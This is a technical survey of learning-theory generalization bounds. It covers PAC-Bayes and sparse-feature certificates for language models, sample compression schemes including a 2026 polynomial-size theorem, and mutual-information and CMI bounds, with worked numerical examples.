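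Madras and colleagues then searched for prompts that minimize the bound for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a public collection of online comments. The best prompt was "Is this hate speech?", which has a complexity of 17.4 nats, or 25 bits. Its training error was 13.1% and its test error was 11.2%. The published bound on its error was 46.8% at 90% confidence.

The published inputs do not reproduce the 46.8% figure. With the stated 160 examples, the formula that Madras and colleagues cite gives 61%, and reaching 46.8% would take about 255 examples. The sharper binary-KL form gives 37% for 160 examples. Both bounds are non-vacuous if the examples are a fixed independent sample. But the search procedure tested promising prompts on more examples than others, so the sample size for each prompt depended on the results. A rigorous certificate would have to account for this.

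Madras and colleagues also prove a theorem for priors that depend on part of the data, but it bounds the average gap over samples, and their experiments use a different bound. One of their priors came from prompts found in an earlier run on the same task. Unless that run used separate examples, the prior depends on the sample and its certificate of 69.5% is invalid. The certificate is also vacuous for a yes-or-no question.

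### Sparse features

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) avoids compression and fine-tuning. It uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The aim is for the number of features in use, rather than the number of weights, to determine the margin.

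Both networks are fixed before the evaluation text is drawn. The only remaining choice is which $P$ of the dictionary's $M$ features to allow. There are $\binom MP$ such choices, and the bound replaces the logarithm of this number with the upper limit

$$P\ln\frac{eM}{P}.$$

Further terms in the bound account for the difference between the language model and its sparse approximation. For Gemma-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, the certified bound from 70,000 sequences of 32 tokens is 13.60 bits per token, compared with 17.97 for a uniform guess.

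Since the model is fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality applies to it directly, and Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that it would give a tighter bound than theirs. The difference is large. They measured Gemma's smoothed loss on these sequences at no more than about 7.0 bits, and the Hoeffding margin is below 0.1. They prefer their own bound because it is meant to explain generalization by the sparsity of the model's features.

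The detailed breakdown for Gemma does not support that explanation. The allowed set contains 15,985 of the 16,384 features, or 98% of the dictionary, and the term for choosing it accounts for 6.49 of the 13.60 bits. Choosing which 15,985 features to keep is the same as choosing which 399 to leave out, and counting the choices that way reduces the term to about 2.2 bits. If the set contained every feature, there would be only one possible choice and the term should be zero, but the formula would give its largest value.

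## What follows when a few training examples determine the model?

The Occam bound requires a decoder fixed before anyone sees the sample, so a description has to specify every number in the model. In a *sample compression scheme*, the decoder can also use a few of the training examples, and the description only has to identify which ones. Littlestone and Warmuth introduced these schemes in 1986 because many learning algorithms return a model that depends on only a few examples.

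Suppose points in the plane have label 1 inside some unknown upright rectangle and 0 outside it. A natural algorithm returns the smallest upright rectangle that contains all the positive training examples. The leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest positive examples determine this rectangle, so someone who receives only these four can redraw it and label the rest of the sample correctly.

*Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) defines a sample compression scheme as a pair of functions. The *compressor* receives the whole sample and outputs a *compression set* of at most $k$ examples and at most $b$ bits of *side information*. The *reconstructor* receives only these and outputs a model, which must label every example in the original sample correctly. The same $k$ and $b$ must work for samples of any size, provided that some model in the class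 fits the sample perfectly.

### The other examples are a test set

If we fix $k$ positions in the sample and a string of side information in advance, the reconstructor's output depends only on the examples at those positions, so the other $n-k$ examples are a test set for it. A reconstructed model with population risk above $\varepsilon$ gets all $n-k$ of these examples right with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^{n-k}\le e^{-\varepsilon(n-k)}$.

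The compressor actually chooses the positions and the string after seeing the sample. A union bound over all $\binom nk2^b$ choices allows for this. With probability at least $1-\delta$, a reconstructed model that fits the whole sample satisfies

$$R(h)\le\frac{\ln\binom nk+b\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{n-k}.$$

With $n=1{,}000$, $k=4$ and no side information, the rectangle's four examples can be chosen in about 41 billion ways, and the natural logarithm of that number is 24.4. (If fewer than four examples determine the rectangle, any others can fill the remaining places, because extra positive examples lie inside it and the reconstructor ignores negative ones.) At 95% confidence the certificate is $(24.4+3.0)/996$, or about 2.8%. It would be 0.3% for a rectangle fixed in advance that made no errors on 996 examples, so choosing the four examples from the data raises the certificate by about 2.5 percentage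 points.

Four examples can specify any rectangle, but finite strings of bits can't specify them all, because a rectangle's corners are real numbers. Cai and colleagues point out that coding a model in bits is the special case of a scheme that keeps no examples and puts everything into the side information.

If the model makes errors on the other $n-k$ examples, Hoeffding's inequality replaces the calculation above. The bound becomes the error rate on those examples plus the square root of half the previous bound.

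### Few support vectors and many

A *support vector machine* (SVM) separates two classes with the hyperplane that leaves the widest margin between them. Only the examples nearest the boundary, the *support vectors*, determine where it lies. Retraining on them alone gives the same hyperplane, so they are a compression set. Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami (2025), in *Sample Compression Scheme Reductions*, note that $d+1$ of them are enough in $d$ dimensions. But SVMs often work in very high-dimensional feature spaces, where the number depends on the data.

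Since $k$ is unknown until training ends, the bound has to hold for every size at once. One way to ensure this is to give size $k$ a share $6/(\pi^2(k+1)^2)$ of the failure probability, since these shares add up to 1. For an SVM with no errors on 1,000 training examples, the error bound is then 6.3% with 10 support vectors, 37% with 100 and 89% with 300. Using $(1-\varepsilon)^{n-k}$ without the exponential approximation lowers the last figure to 59%, which is still above the 50% error of random guessing. The three classifiers could come from the same class and have the same training error.

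Fewer examples determine the model when the margin is wide. The perceptron, an older linear method, changes its weights only when it makes a mistake. With inputs of length 1 and a margin of $\gamma$, it needs on the order of $1/\gamma^2$ examples, whatever the dimension. Noisy labels increase the number. In the usual error-tolerant SVM, every misclassified training example is a support vector, so random labels lead to a large compression set and a vacuous bound.

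### Avoiding the logarithm

In the general bound, each chosen example contributes roughly $\ln(n/k)+1$ nats. The rectangle and the SVM can avoid this growth with $n$ because they are *stable*, meaning that removing examples outside the compression set never changes the model.

To see why this helps, divide the sample in advance into $2k$ blocks. The compression set touches at most $k$ of them, so some half of the blocks contains all of it. By stability, training on that half gives the same model as training on everything, and the other half is a test set. There are at most $4^k$ ways to choose half of the blocks, however large $n$ is. With no training errors, the union bound gives

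$$R(h)\le\frac{2\left(k\ln4+\ln(1/\delta)\right)}{n-2k},$$

where the $2k$ in the denominator allows for blocks of slightly unequal size. Mansouri and Zilles (2022) state an equivalent result in *A Labelled Sample Compression Scheme of Size at Most Quadratic*. For the rectangle, it lowers the certificate from 2.8% to 1.7%, even though the test set is only half as large.

### Pick-to-Learn

With ordinary training, a neural network depends on all its training examples. *Pick-to-Learn*, a method by Paccagnan and colleagues, puts the training procedure inside a loop so that the final network depends on only a few chosen examples. The loop starts with a model fixed in advance and an empty set $T$. Each pass finds the example outside $T$ on which the current model has the highest loss, adds it to $T$, and trains the model on $T$. The loop stops when the model does well enough on everything outside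 $T$, for instance when it classifies all of those examples correctly.

The set $T$ is a compression set because running the loop on $T$ alone repeats the same picks in the same order. At every step, the worst remaining example in the full sample belongs to $T$, so it is also the worst remaining example in $T$. This requires fixing the random seeds and the tie-breaking rule beforehand. By the same argument, deleting an example that the loop never picks has no effect, so the method is also stable.

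The fewer examples the network needs, the tighter the bound. Suppose the loop picks 1,000 of 60,000 images and the network then classifies the other 59,000 correctly. The general bound limits the error rate to 8.6%, and the stable version limits it to 4.8%, including the allowance for not knowing $k$ in advance. With 5,000 picks, the stable version gives 28%. The general bound counts only the information needed to identify which images were picked, about 5 nats per image with 1,000 picks, and not the images' contents.

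Bazinet and colleagues describe Pick-to-Learn as very effective at producing tight bounds for deep networks, and they use sample compression as one way to certify surrogates for ordinary networks. On its own, the certificate applies to the network trained on $T$. Training on the remaining images too might improve the network, but the result would no longer depend on $T$ alone. Bazinet and colleagues also point out that *coresets*, small subsets chosen to stand in for a whole training set, fit the same theorem, and they know of no earlier work on that connection.

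The theorem in question, which Bazinet and others published in 2025, covers real-valued losses. Let $m=n-k$ be the number of examples outside the compression set, let $\hat R_{\text{rest}}$ be the average loss on them, and let $\Lambda$ be the distance between the smallest and largest possible loss. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every compression set at once,

$$R(h)\le\hat R_{\text{rest}}(h)+\Lambda\sqrt{\frac1{2m}\ln\left(\frac{2\sqrt m}{\delta}\cdot\frac{\pi^2(k+1)^2}{6}\binom nk\right)}.$$

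(The factor $2\sqrt m$ is the one from Maurer's PAC-Bayes bound. Hoeffding's inequality would do without it here, but it adds only about 6 nats.)

This bound is hard to make useful for the cross-entropy loss because the range $\Lambda$ is large. If the network's probabilities cannot fall below $10^{-5}$, the loss ranges up to 11.5 nats. A compression set of 1,000 out of 60,000 examples then gives a margin of 2.39 nats, which is more than the 2.30-nat loss of a uniform guess among ten classes. With a compression set of 100 examples, the margin is 0.91 nats.

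### Does every learnable class have a small scheme?

A small compression scheme guarantees generalization. Littlestone and Warmuth asked whether, conversely, every class of finite VC dimension $d$ has a compression scheme whose size depends only on $d$, and not on the number of examples. In 1995, Floyd and Warmuth conjectured that order $d$ examples are enough, which is known as the *sample compression conjecture*. No smaller order is possible in general.

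Many structured classes have schemes of size $d$. For balls in $d-1$ dimensions, *Sample compression schemes for balls in structurally sparse graphs* (2026) traces such a scheme to work by Ben-David and Litman, so three examples are enough for discs in the plane. For arbitrary classes, the best early schemes kept on the order of $d\log n$ examples, a number that grows with the sample size.

*Proper PAC learning is compressing* (Moran and Yehudayoff, 2015) removed the dependence on $n$. For any weighting of the training examples, a small subset of them is enough to train a model with low weighted error. By a minimax argument, there is then a mixture of such models from which a randomly drawn model is probably right on any given training example. A majority vote of enough models drawn from this mixture is right on all of them. The scheme stores the examples used to train each model in the vote.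 The number of models needed depends on the *dual* VC dimension, which exchanges the roles of inputs and models and can be exponential in $d$, so the total size is $2^{O(d)}$.

Floyd and Warmuth had also suggested placing each class inside a larger, well-structured class known to compress well. Chase, Chornomaz and others ruled this out in 2024, and the obstacle was again the dual dimension. They proved that for some classes of VC dimension $d$, every structured class of the relevant kind that contains them has a VC dimension exponential in $d$.

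### The 2026 theorem

In November 2026, Cai and colleagues proved that every class of VC dimension $d$ has a scheme with $O(d^2\log^2d)$ examples and $O(d\log^2d)$ bits of side information. Cogentic, a system of AI agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, found the proof autonomously. It had instructions to prove the full conjecture or, failing that, a weaker result, but no hints about the approach. Its first scheme had a size of about $d^{16}$, which it improved in stages to the final bound. The whole effort cost about $344 at the model's public prices. Cai and colleagues then simplified the proof and wrote it up.

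Like Moran and Yehudayoff's scheme, the new scheme reconstructs a vote, but it does not store the voters one by one. It fixes an order on the models in advance. (By an argument of Ben-David and Litman, finite classes suffice.) Given a set $W$ of unlabeled training inputs, two models belong to the same cell if they label $W$ identically, which gives at most $(|W|+1)^d$ cells. The first model in each cell becomes a voter, so the reconstructor can compute the whole list of voters from $W$.

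Labelled examples supply the voters' weights. Suppose that some mixture of the $N$ voters is wrong with probability at most 1/4 on every training example. The compressor starts with equal weights, finds the training example on which the weighted voters do worst, lowers the weights of the voters that are wrong there, and repeats. After $t$ rounds, the average weight on wrong answers is at most

$$\frac14+\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2t}}$$

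on every training example. This is below one half once $t$ exceeds $8\ln N$, which is of order $d\log d$, and the vote is then right on the whole sample. The reconstructor can repeat these steps from the labelled examples used in them. The side information gives their order.

The hard part is choosing $W$ so that good models come first in their cells. A model that fits the sample may come after a bad one in the order, and the two share a cell until $W$ contains an input on which they disagree. The construction starts with $W$ empty and all probability on one model that fits the sample. Each round shifts probability towards earlier models in the same cell, as far as a small error allowance permits. The shift is an equilibrium of a game in which two players each draw a model from the same cell and the player with the earlier model wins. Linear-programming duality then gives a distribution over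 training inputs whose inputs tend to separate models that are far apart in the order.

What happens next depends on how the probability is spread within the cells:

- If at least half of the total probability lies in cells dominated by a single model, one more batch of inputs makes those models the first in their new, smaller cells. Together they hold over a quarter of the probability, which is enough for the vote, and the construction ends.
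- Otherwise, a batch of order $d\log d$ inputs splits the cells and raises the entropy of their probabilities by more than 1/128 of a bit.

The entropy is at most $d\log_2(|W|+1)$, so the construction ends after order $d\log d$ rounds. Multiplying the number of rounds by the number of inputs added in each gives a total of order $d^2\log^2d$ inputs.

The theorem doesn't help compute certificates. With the constants in the proof, the limit on $|W|$ for $d=4$ is more than 77 billion inputs, but the rectangles, which have VC dimension 4, need only four examples. Even with small constants, VC theory already guarantees an error of $\varepsilon$ from order $d/\varepsilon$ examples, which is better than a scheme of size $d^2$ can give. The theorem matters because it shows that learnability implies compression to a size polynomial in $d$, whereas the best earlier guarantee was exponential.

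### What remains open

Cai and colleagues describe the conjecture itself, with size of order $d$, as still open. Several earlier papers had announced related results or results at least as strong as theirs, but later work does not rely on those earlier results.

Chase (2022), in *Optimally compressing VC classes*, announced a compression scheme of size exactly $d$. The version posted the next day is empty, which indicates that the paper was withdrawn. Chase later helped rule out the embedding approach.

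Mansouri and Zilles announced a scheme of size $O(d^2)$ for finite classes, which would be slightly better than the 2026 theorem. But Attias and colleagues still gave $2^{O(d)}$ as the general result in 2025, and Cai and colleagues treat the polynomial question as open until their own proof. Mansouri and Zilles's construction also appears to fail on a simple class of $n$ models on $n$ inputs, where each model answers 1 on a different input and 0 on the rest. This class has VC dimension 1. The construction ranks each model by how many examples it takes to identify it on the worst subset of the inputs. That number is $n-1$ for every model here, because if the subset leaves out only the input where the model answers 1, the model is all zeros, and ruling out the other models takes all $n-1$ remaining inputs. The quadratic bound in the proof applies to a different quantity, for which the easiest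 model can be chosen separately for each subset, and which equals 1 for this class.

In *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension*, Liu and Li (2026) compress complete models, whereas a sample compression scheme must also handle samples that leave most of the model undetermined. Their proof assumes that in every finite class of VC dimension $d$, some $d$ examples single out one model. This contradicts a result, cited by Mansouri and Zilles, that the number of examples needed can be $5d/3$.

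With infinitely many possible labels, a learnable class may have no compression scheme of bounded size. Pabbaraju constructed such a class, for which the size of every scheme must grow almost as fast as $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. Attias and colleagues showed that a learnable class can also lack a bounded-size scheme with only two labels, when the model must withstand small adversarial changes to its inputs.

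## How does information about the training data bound the generalization gap?

A learned model may depend on a few training examples, as in sample compression, or slightly on all of them. *Mutual information* covers both cases, because it measures how much the model reveals about the sample as a whole. Suppose an algorithm turns a random sample $S$ into a model $W$, possibly making random choices of its own. Let $P_{W|S}$ be the distribution of models that it produces from $S$, and let $P_W$ be the average of these distributions over all samples. Then

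$$I(W;S)=\mathbb E_S\left[\mathrm{KL}(P_{W|S}\,\|\,P_W)\right].$$

An algorithm that ignores its data has $I(W;S)=0$, and one that picks from a fixed list of $M$ models has $I(W;S)$ of at most $\ln M$ nats. Hellström and colleagues describe the algorithm as a communication channel from the data to the model, and trace bounds of this kind to a 2006 paper by Zhang.

### The average-case version of PAC-Bayes

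The PAC-Bayes proof showed that, for every sample, prior $P$ and posterior $Q$,

$$\lambda\left(R(Q)-\hat R_S(Q)\right)\le\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln Z_S,$$

and then limited $\ln Z_S$ for most samples. Here we take the average over samples instead. Suppose that each model's loss strays from its mean no more than a Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ would. The average of $\ln Z_S$ is then at most $\lambda^2\sigma^2/2n$. With $Q=P_{W|S}$,

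$$\mathbb E\left[R(W)-\hat R_S(W)\right]\le\frac{\mathbb E_S\left[\mathrm{KL}(P_{W|S}\|P)\right]}\lambda+\frac{\lambda\sigma^2}{2n}.$$

The left side does not involve the prior, so we can use whichever prior makes the right side smallest. That is the oracle prior $P_W$, for which the average KL divergence is $I(W;S)$. The best $\lambda$ then gives

$$\mathbb E\left[R(W)-\hat R_S(W)\right]\le\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2I(W;S)}{n}}.$$

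Choosing $\lambda$ this way needs no union bound, because $I(W;S)$ does not vary with the sample. Russo and Zou (2016) proved a version for finitely many models, and *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (Xu and Raginsky, 2017) extended it to infinite classes.

For losses between 0 and 1 we can take $\sigma=1/2$, and the bound becomes $\sqrt{I(W;S)/2n}$. With 60,000 examples, it guarantees an average gap of at most 0.1 if $I(W;S)$ is at most 1,200 nats, the same limit as in the Occam bound. But computing $I(W;S)$ is harder than counting the bits in a description, because it would require knowing the data distribution and the result of training on every possible sample.

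The guarantee is also weaker because it bounds only the average gap. Xu and Raginsky give another version that applies to individual training sets. By their formula, keeping the gap within 0.1 with 95% probability at $n=60{,}000$ requires that the learned model contain at most about 15 nats of information about the training data.

### When the information is infinite

The bound is infinite for many ordinary algorithms, because a single real number can carry unlimited information. Suppose the data are independent draws from a Gaussian with variance 1, and the algorithm outputs their average. The sample determines this real number exactly, so $I(W;S)$ is infinite. Yet the algorithm hardly overfits, since its average gap under squared error is only $2/n$.

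Rounding the output makes the information finite but doesn't help much for a large network. A million 32-bit weights can contain enough information about the training data to make the margin 13.6, the same as in the union bound.

In 2019 Bu, Zou and Veeravalli proposed measuring the information about one example at a time. Lu, Frey and colleagues (2026), in *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors*, state the result for losses between 0 and 1 as

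$$\mathbb E\left[R(W)-\hat R_S(W)\right]\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sqrt{\frac{I(W;Z_i)}2},$$

where $Z_i$ is the $i$-th training example. It holds because the gap is an average over examples, and the argument above works for each example separately. It is never larger than the original bound, because the terms $I(W;Z_i)$ add up to at most $I(W;S)$ when the examples are independent.

When $W$ is the average of $n$ independent Gaussian examples, $I(W;Z_i)=\tfrac12\ln\frac n{n-1}$, or about $1/(2n)$. This is small because one example barely shifts the average, although someone who knew the average and the other $n-1$ examples could work out the remaining example exactly. With 10,000 examples and a loss between 0 and 1, the bound on the expected generalization gap is 0.005.

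The individual-sample bound still fails for algorithms that copy parts of an example into the model, such as the smallest-rectangle algorithm from the last section. Each positive example has some chance of setting an edge of the rectangle, and that edge then shares a coordinate exactly with the example. A rectangle learned from other data would match that coordinate with probability zero, so $I(W;Z_i)$ is infinite.

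### One bit per example

Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, solved this by limiting what each example can contribute to one bit. Imagine a *supersample* $\tilde Z$ of $n$ pairs of independent examples. A fair coin flip $U_i$ decides which example of pair $i$ goes into the training set. The other is a ghost example, which exists only in the analysis, as in VC theory. The *conditional mutual information* (CMI) is

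$$\mathrm{CMI}=I(W;U\,|\,\tilde Z),$$

the information that the model gives about the coin flips to an observer who already knows all $2n$ examples. It is at most $n$ bits, or $n\ln2$ nats. If a model contains an exact copy of one training photograph and nothing else about the sample, it reveals one bit, because the observer learns only which photograph of the pair the algorithm used.

Four of the $2n$ examples determine the smallest rectangle, so its CMI is finite and at most $4\ln(2n)$, which is about 30 nats for $n=1{,}000$.

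To derive the bound for losses between 0 and 1, let $D_i$ be the model's loss on the second example of pair $i$ minus its loss on the first. Let $s_i$ be $+1$ if the first example was in the training set and $-1$ if the second was. Then $s_iD_i$ is the ghost loss minus the training loss. The model is independent of the ghost examples, so their average loss is an unbiased estimate of the population risk, and

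$$\mathbb E\left[R(W)-\hat R_S(W)\right]=\mathbb E\left[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^ns_iD_i\right].$$

Now replace the signs with fresh coin flips $s_i'$ that had no influence on training. The sum then has mean zero for every model and supersample. Each term lies between $-1$ and $1$, so Hoeffding's lemma gives

$$\mathbb E\left[e^{\frac\lambda n\sum_is_i'D_i}\right]\le e^{\lambda^2/2n}.$$

The change-of-measure inequality takes us from the fresh flips back to the real ones, and the KL divergence it adds is the CMI. The average gap is therefore at most $\mathrm{CMI}/\lambda+\lambda/2n$, and the best $\lambda$ gives

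$$\mathbb E\left[R(W)-\hat R_S(W)\right]\le\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{CMI}}n}.$$

The CMI is never larger than $I(W;S)$, but the CMI bound has a larger constant. If the two quantities were equal, the CMI bound would be twice the earlier bound, because its proof compares two random losses instead of comparing one loss with its mean.

An algorithm that reveals its whole training set has a CMI of $n\ln2$, which makes the square-root bound $\sqrt{2\ln2}\approx1.18$. This bound falls below 1 only if the model reveals less than half a nat, or 0.72 bits, per example. Steinke and Zakynthinou describe their bounds as non-vacuous when CMI is below $n$ bits. That threshold is too high for the square-root bound, but it is about right for their bound for models without training errors, $1.5\,\mathrm{CMI}/n$.

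The best constant in that case is $1/\ln2\approx1.44$. To get it, repeat the proof with $\ln2$ times the ghost loss, minus a very large multiple of the training loss, in place of $s_iD_i$. If a model is wrong on only one example of a pair, the exponential is 2 for one outcome of the fresh coin flip and nearly 0 for the other, so it averages about 1. The result is

$$\mathbb E[R(W)]\le\frac{\mathrm{CMI}}{n\ln2}.$$

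The average error is at most the number of bits the model reveals about the training data, divided by the number of training examples. For the rectangle with 1,000 examples, the average error is at most 4.4%.

CMI is an average over runs, so a low value does not rule out rare failures. If an algorithm memorizes its sample on 5% of runs and outputs a fixed model on the others, its CMI is about 5% of $n$ bits. A bound based on CMI alone therefore cannot guarantee a failure probability below about 5%. Steinke and Zakynthinou consider this limitation inherent in any measure that averages over runs.

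### From the weights to the losses

The weights of a network can contain a lot of information about the training data that has no effect on the generalization gap. For example, a network could store copies of its training photographs in weights that never affect its predictions. Its CMI would be $n$ bits and the bound would be 1.18, however well the network generalized.

The proof above depends on the model only through the loss differences $D_i$, so we can replace $W$ with anything that determines them. *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms* (Harutyunyan and others, 2021) uses the predictions on the supersample, which gives *functional CMI*. *Evaluated CMI*, which Steinke and Zakynthinou defined and Hellström and Durisi developed further in 2022, uses the losses. In 2023, Wang and Mao used only the loss differences.

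Each replacement can reduce the information about the coin flips but cannot increase it. This is the *data-processing inequality*, and it applies because we can compute the predictions from the model and the supersample, the losses from the predictions and labels, and the differences from the losses, without using the coin flips again. Going from predictions to losses discards which wrong class the model chose. (With two classes there is only one wrong answer, so this step loses nothing.) Going from losses to differences discards whether the model got both examples right or both wrong.

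These tighter bounds apply to fewer losses. A bound on the CMI of the model limits the generalization gap for every loss between 0 and 1, while a bound on evaluated CMI does so only for the loss used to define it.

One can also measure the information in small groups of pairs instead of all $n$ at once. Harutyunyan and others proved that such bounds never get smaller as the groups grow, so single pairs are best. For loss differences, the single-pair bound is

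$$\mathbb E\left[R(W)-\hat R_S(W)\right]\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sqrt{2\,I(D_i;U_i)}.$$

*Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) interprets this kind of information as a membership test. If a model's losses have the same distribution on training examples as on other examples, they can't be used to tell which examples the model trained on, and the generalization gap is zero.

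### What one has to measure

The random-label experiment of Zhang and colleagues provides realistic numbers for a worked example. The small Inception network made no training errors on CIFAR-10 and had a test error of 14.25%. When a training image is paired with a test image, any error must be on the test image, so an error completely reveals the coin flip that determined which image was used for training. If the network classifies both images correctly, the loss difference gives no information about the flip. The information per pair is therefore 0.1425 bits, or 0.0988 nats, assuming that these error rates are typical of repeated training.

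| Labels | Gap | Information per pair (bits) | $\sqrt{2I}$ | $\sqrt{2\,\mathbb E[D^2]\,I}$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.444 | 0.168 |
| Random | 0.902 | 0.902 | 1.118 | 1.062 |

The last column includes a refinement from *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi, 2025), which uses the measured mean square of the loss differences instead of assuming they can be as large as 1. The bound for models without training errors equals the gap exactly, because the gap is the number of bits per pair. Lu and colleagues describe bounds based on binarized losses as exact in general.

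But to calculate the information, we had to know how often the network errs on images outside its training set, which is the test error. Calculated this way, the bound restates the result of a held-out test. It can explain generalization only if we can bound the information by analyzing the algorithm, without measuring the test error.

Estimating the versions that condition on the supersample requires retraining. One fixes $2n$ real examples, flips the coins, trains a network on the selected half and records its predictions or losses. After repeating this many times with new flips of the coins, one can estimate how well the records for each pair predict its coin flip. With thirty sets of flips for each of five supersamples, one trains 150 networks.

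With so few runs, chance patterns also look like information. If a pair's two 0–1 losses vary at random, an estimate from 30 runs is too high by roughly 0.05 nats, enough to raise that pair's term in the bound by about 0.3. The result estimates a limit on the average gap and does not guarantee a limit for any one network. Information is even harder to estimate for the weights themselves because there are so many of them. Lu and colleagues say this difficulty keeps the bounds from practical use.

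A *leave-one-out* version uses a supersample of $n+1$ examples and leaves one out at random, which reduces the number of possible training sets from $2^n$ to $n+1$. Lu and colleagues note that it is easier to compute but less tight. For the Inception network with true labels and 50,000 training images, the bound is about 0.91 even if it uses only the losses. One error identifies the left-out image among 50,001, which provides 10.8 nats of information instead of 0.69.

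Sefidgaran and colleagues still base the bound on the weights, but they measure the information in a compressed copy of the model. They project the weights onto a few random directions and round the result, then add a term for any difference between the original model's generalization gap and the copy's. On several problems constructed to make the ordinary CMI bound fail, their bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The compressed copy is needed only for the analysis.

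### Information that accumulates during training

If training adds random noise at every step, we can bound the information by analysis. *Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* is a method of this type. It updates the weights by

$$W_t=W_{t-1}-\eta\,g_t+\xi_t,$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient of the training loss, $\eta$ is the step size and $\xi_t$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every weight.

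Publishing all the intermediate weights could only reveal more about the sample than the final weights do. By the chain rule for mutual information, which Xu and Raginsky apply to algorithms that run in sequence,

$$I(W_T;S)\le\sum_{t=1}^TI(W_t;S\,|\,W_0,\dots,W_{t-1}).$$

Given the earlier weights, the sample affects $W_t$ only by shifting the centre of a Gaussian. Two Gaussians with the same noise and centres a distance $a$ apart have a KL divergence of $a^2/2\sigma^2$. If $\bar g_t$ is any prediction of the gradient from the earlier weights, step $t$ therefore reveals at most

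$$\frac{\eta^2\,\mathbb E\left[\|g_t-\bar g_t\|^2\right]}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Suppose gradients have length at most 1, the step size is 0.01, and we predict a gradient of zero. With $\sigma=0.01$, each step reveals at most half a nat, so the budget of 1,200 nats lasts for 2,400 steps. But in a network with a million weights, the noise in each step has length about $0.01\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}=10$. The gradient moves the weights by at most 0.01 per step, so noise this large would probably ruin the network.

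With the supersample, the observer can predict the training gradient much better by using the average gradient over all $2n$ examples. The training gradient differs from this average by half the difference between the training and ghost gradients. As long as the weights reveal little about the coin flips, the differences within pairs mostly cancel, and the squared distance is at most about $1/n$ instead of 1. With 60,000 examples and $\sigma=0.0001$, the noise per step now has a length of 0.1, and each step reveals about 0.08 nats. After 10,000 steps, the bound on the average gap is 0.17.

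If the network begins to overfit, the training and ghost gradients diverge systematically, and each step reveals more about which examples were used for training. The bound therefore depends on how training goes. Negrea and others used the unpredictability of a random part of the sample to bound the generalization gap of Langevin dynamics in 2019, and Haghifam and others combined the idea with CMI the following year.

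Ordinary stochastic gradient descent adds no Gaussian noise, so $\sigma=0$ and the formula gives infinity. It is also pessimistic for noisy training, because it ignores that later noise can erase information from earlier steps.

### Stability and privacy

Uniform stability $\gamma$ is the largest change in loss that replacing one training example can cause. It limits the generalization gap without measuring information. If we replace the training example $z_i$ with a fresh example $z'$ and retrain, the original model's average loss on $z'$ equals the retrained model's average loss on $z_i$, because $z_i$ and $z'$ come from the same distribution. The average gap is therefore the average difference between the retrained and original models' losses on $z_i$, which is at most $\gamma$.

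Unlike bounds based on CMI, stability bounds extend easily to individual samples. Steinke and Zakynthinou quote an upper bound of $16\gamma^2+2/n$ on the average squared gap. For $\gamma=0.001$ and $n=60{,}000$ examples, Markov's inequality implies that the gap is within 3.1 percentage points at 95% confidence. But the random-label experiment rules out such a small $\gamma$ for large networks.

Differential privacy constrains the distribution of the model itself, rather than its loss as stability does. An $\varepsilon$-differentially private algorithm has a CMI of at most $\varepsilon^2n/2$, so the square-root bound limits the average gap to $\varepsilon$. Sampling from a Gibbs posterior is differentially private, with $\varepsilon=2\lambda/n$ for losses between 0 and 1. Xu and Raginsky quote a tighter bound of $\lambda/(2n)$ on its average gap, for every prior and data distribution. With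 60,000 examples, this bound is 0.05 at $\lambda=6{,}000$ but 0.41 at $\lambda=49{,}000$, the value in the PAC-Bayes example.

Bounding the generalization gap through CMI can give a looser bound than the replacement argument. If replacing one example changes the probability of any set of models by at most 0.01, the CMI is at most $0.01n$ and the square-root bound on the gap is 0.14. The replacement argument bounds the gap by 0.01 without using CMI.

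A $\gamma$-stable algorithm can still have a CMI of $n$ bits, because small changes in the weights can identify the sample while hardly affecting the loss. Steinke and Zakynthinou address this by adding noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the losses, which limits the evaluated CMI to $\gamma^2n^2/2\sigma^2$. For $\gamma=1/n$ and $\sigma=0.1$, this limit is 50 nats at any sample size.

One advantage of CMI is that when several algorithms run separately on the same data, the CMI of their combined output is at most the sum of their individual CMIs. This bound can fail when each algorithm sees the previous one's output. For example, one algorithm could publish a blurred summary of the sample with little CMI, and a second could memorize the sample only if the summary it receives matches. The second algorithm reveals almost nothing when the summary is fixed in advance, but the two together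 reveal the whole sample. A sequence of differentially private algorithms remains differentially private even when each sees the previous outputs, though with a larger $\varepsilon$.

### Recovering the optimal VC rate

When some model in a class of VC dimension $d$ makes no errors, the best possible learner has an average error of order $d/n$. Steinke and Zakynthinou found, for every such class, a learner with no training errors and a CMI of at most $d\ln n+2$, which gives an error bound larger than the optimal rate by a factor of order $\ln n$. They conjectured that some learner has a CMI of order $d$. Haghifam and others showed in 2021 that a learner restricted to models from the class cannot always avoid the logarithm. In 2022 they recovered the optimal rate with a leave-one-out version of evaluated CMI, which applies only to learners that make no training errors.

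*The optimal information complexity of VC Learning* (Hanneke and Wang, 2026) gives a learner whose evaluated CMI is of order $d$ with the original pairs of examples. The learner shuffles the training examples, splits them into five equal parts, trains a base learner on each part and takes a majority vote. It also repeats some examples within each part to imitate independent draws from the sample. If the base learner's average error with $m$ examples is at most $R(m)$, the evaluated CMI of the vote is at most $1920\,nR(n/5)$ bits for every supersample that some model in the class labels correctly. Base learners with $R(m)$ of order $d/m$ already exist, and using one gives a bound of order $d$.

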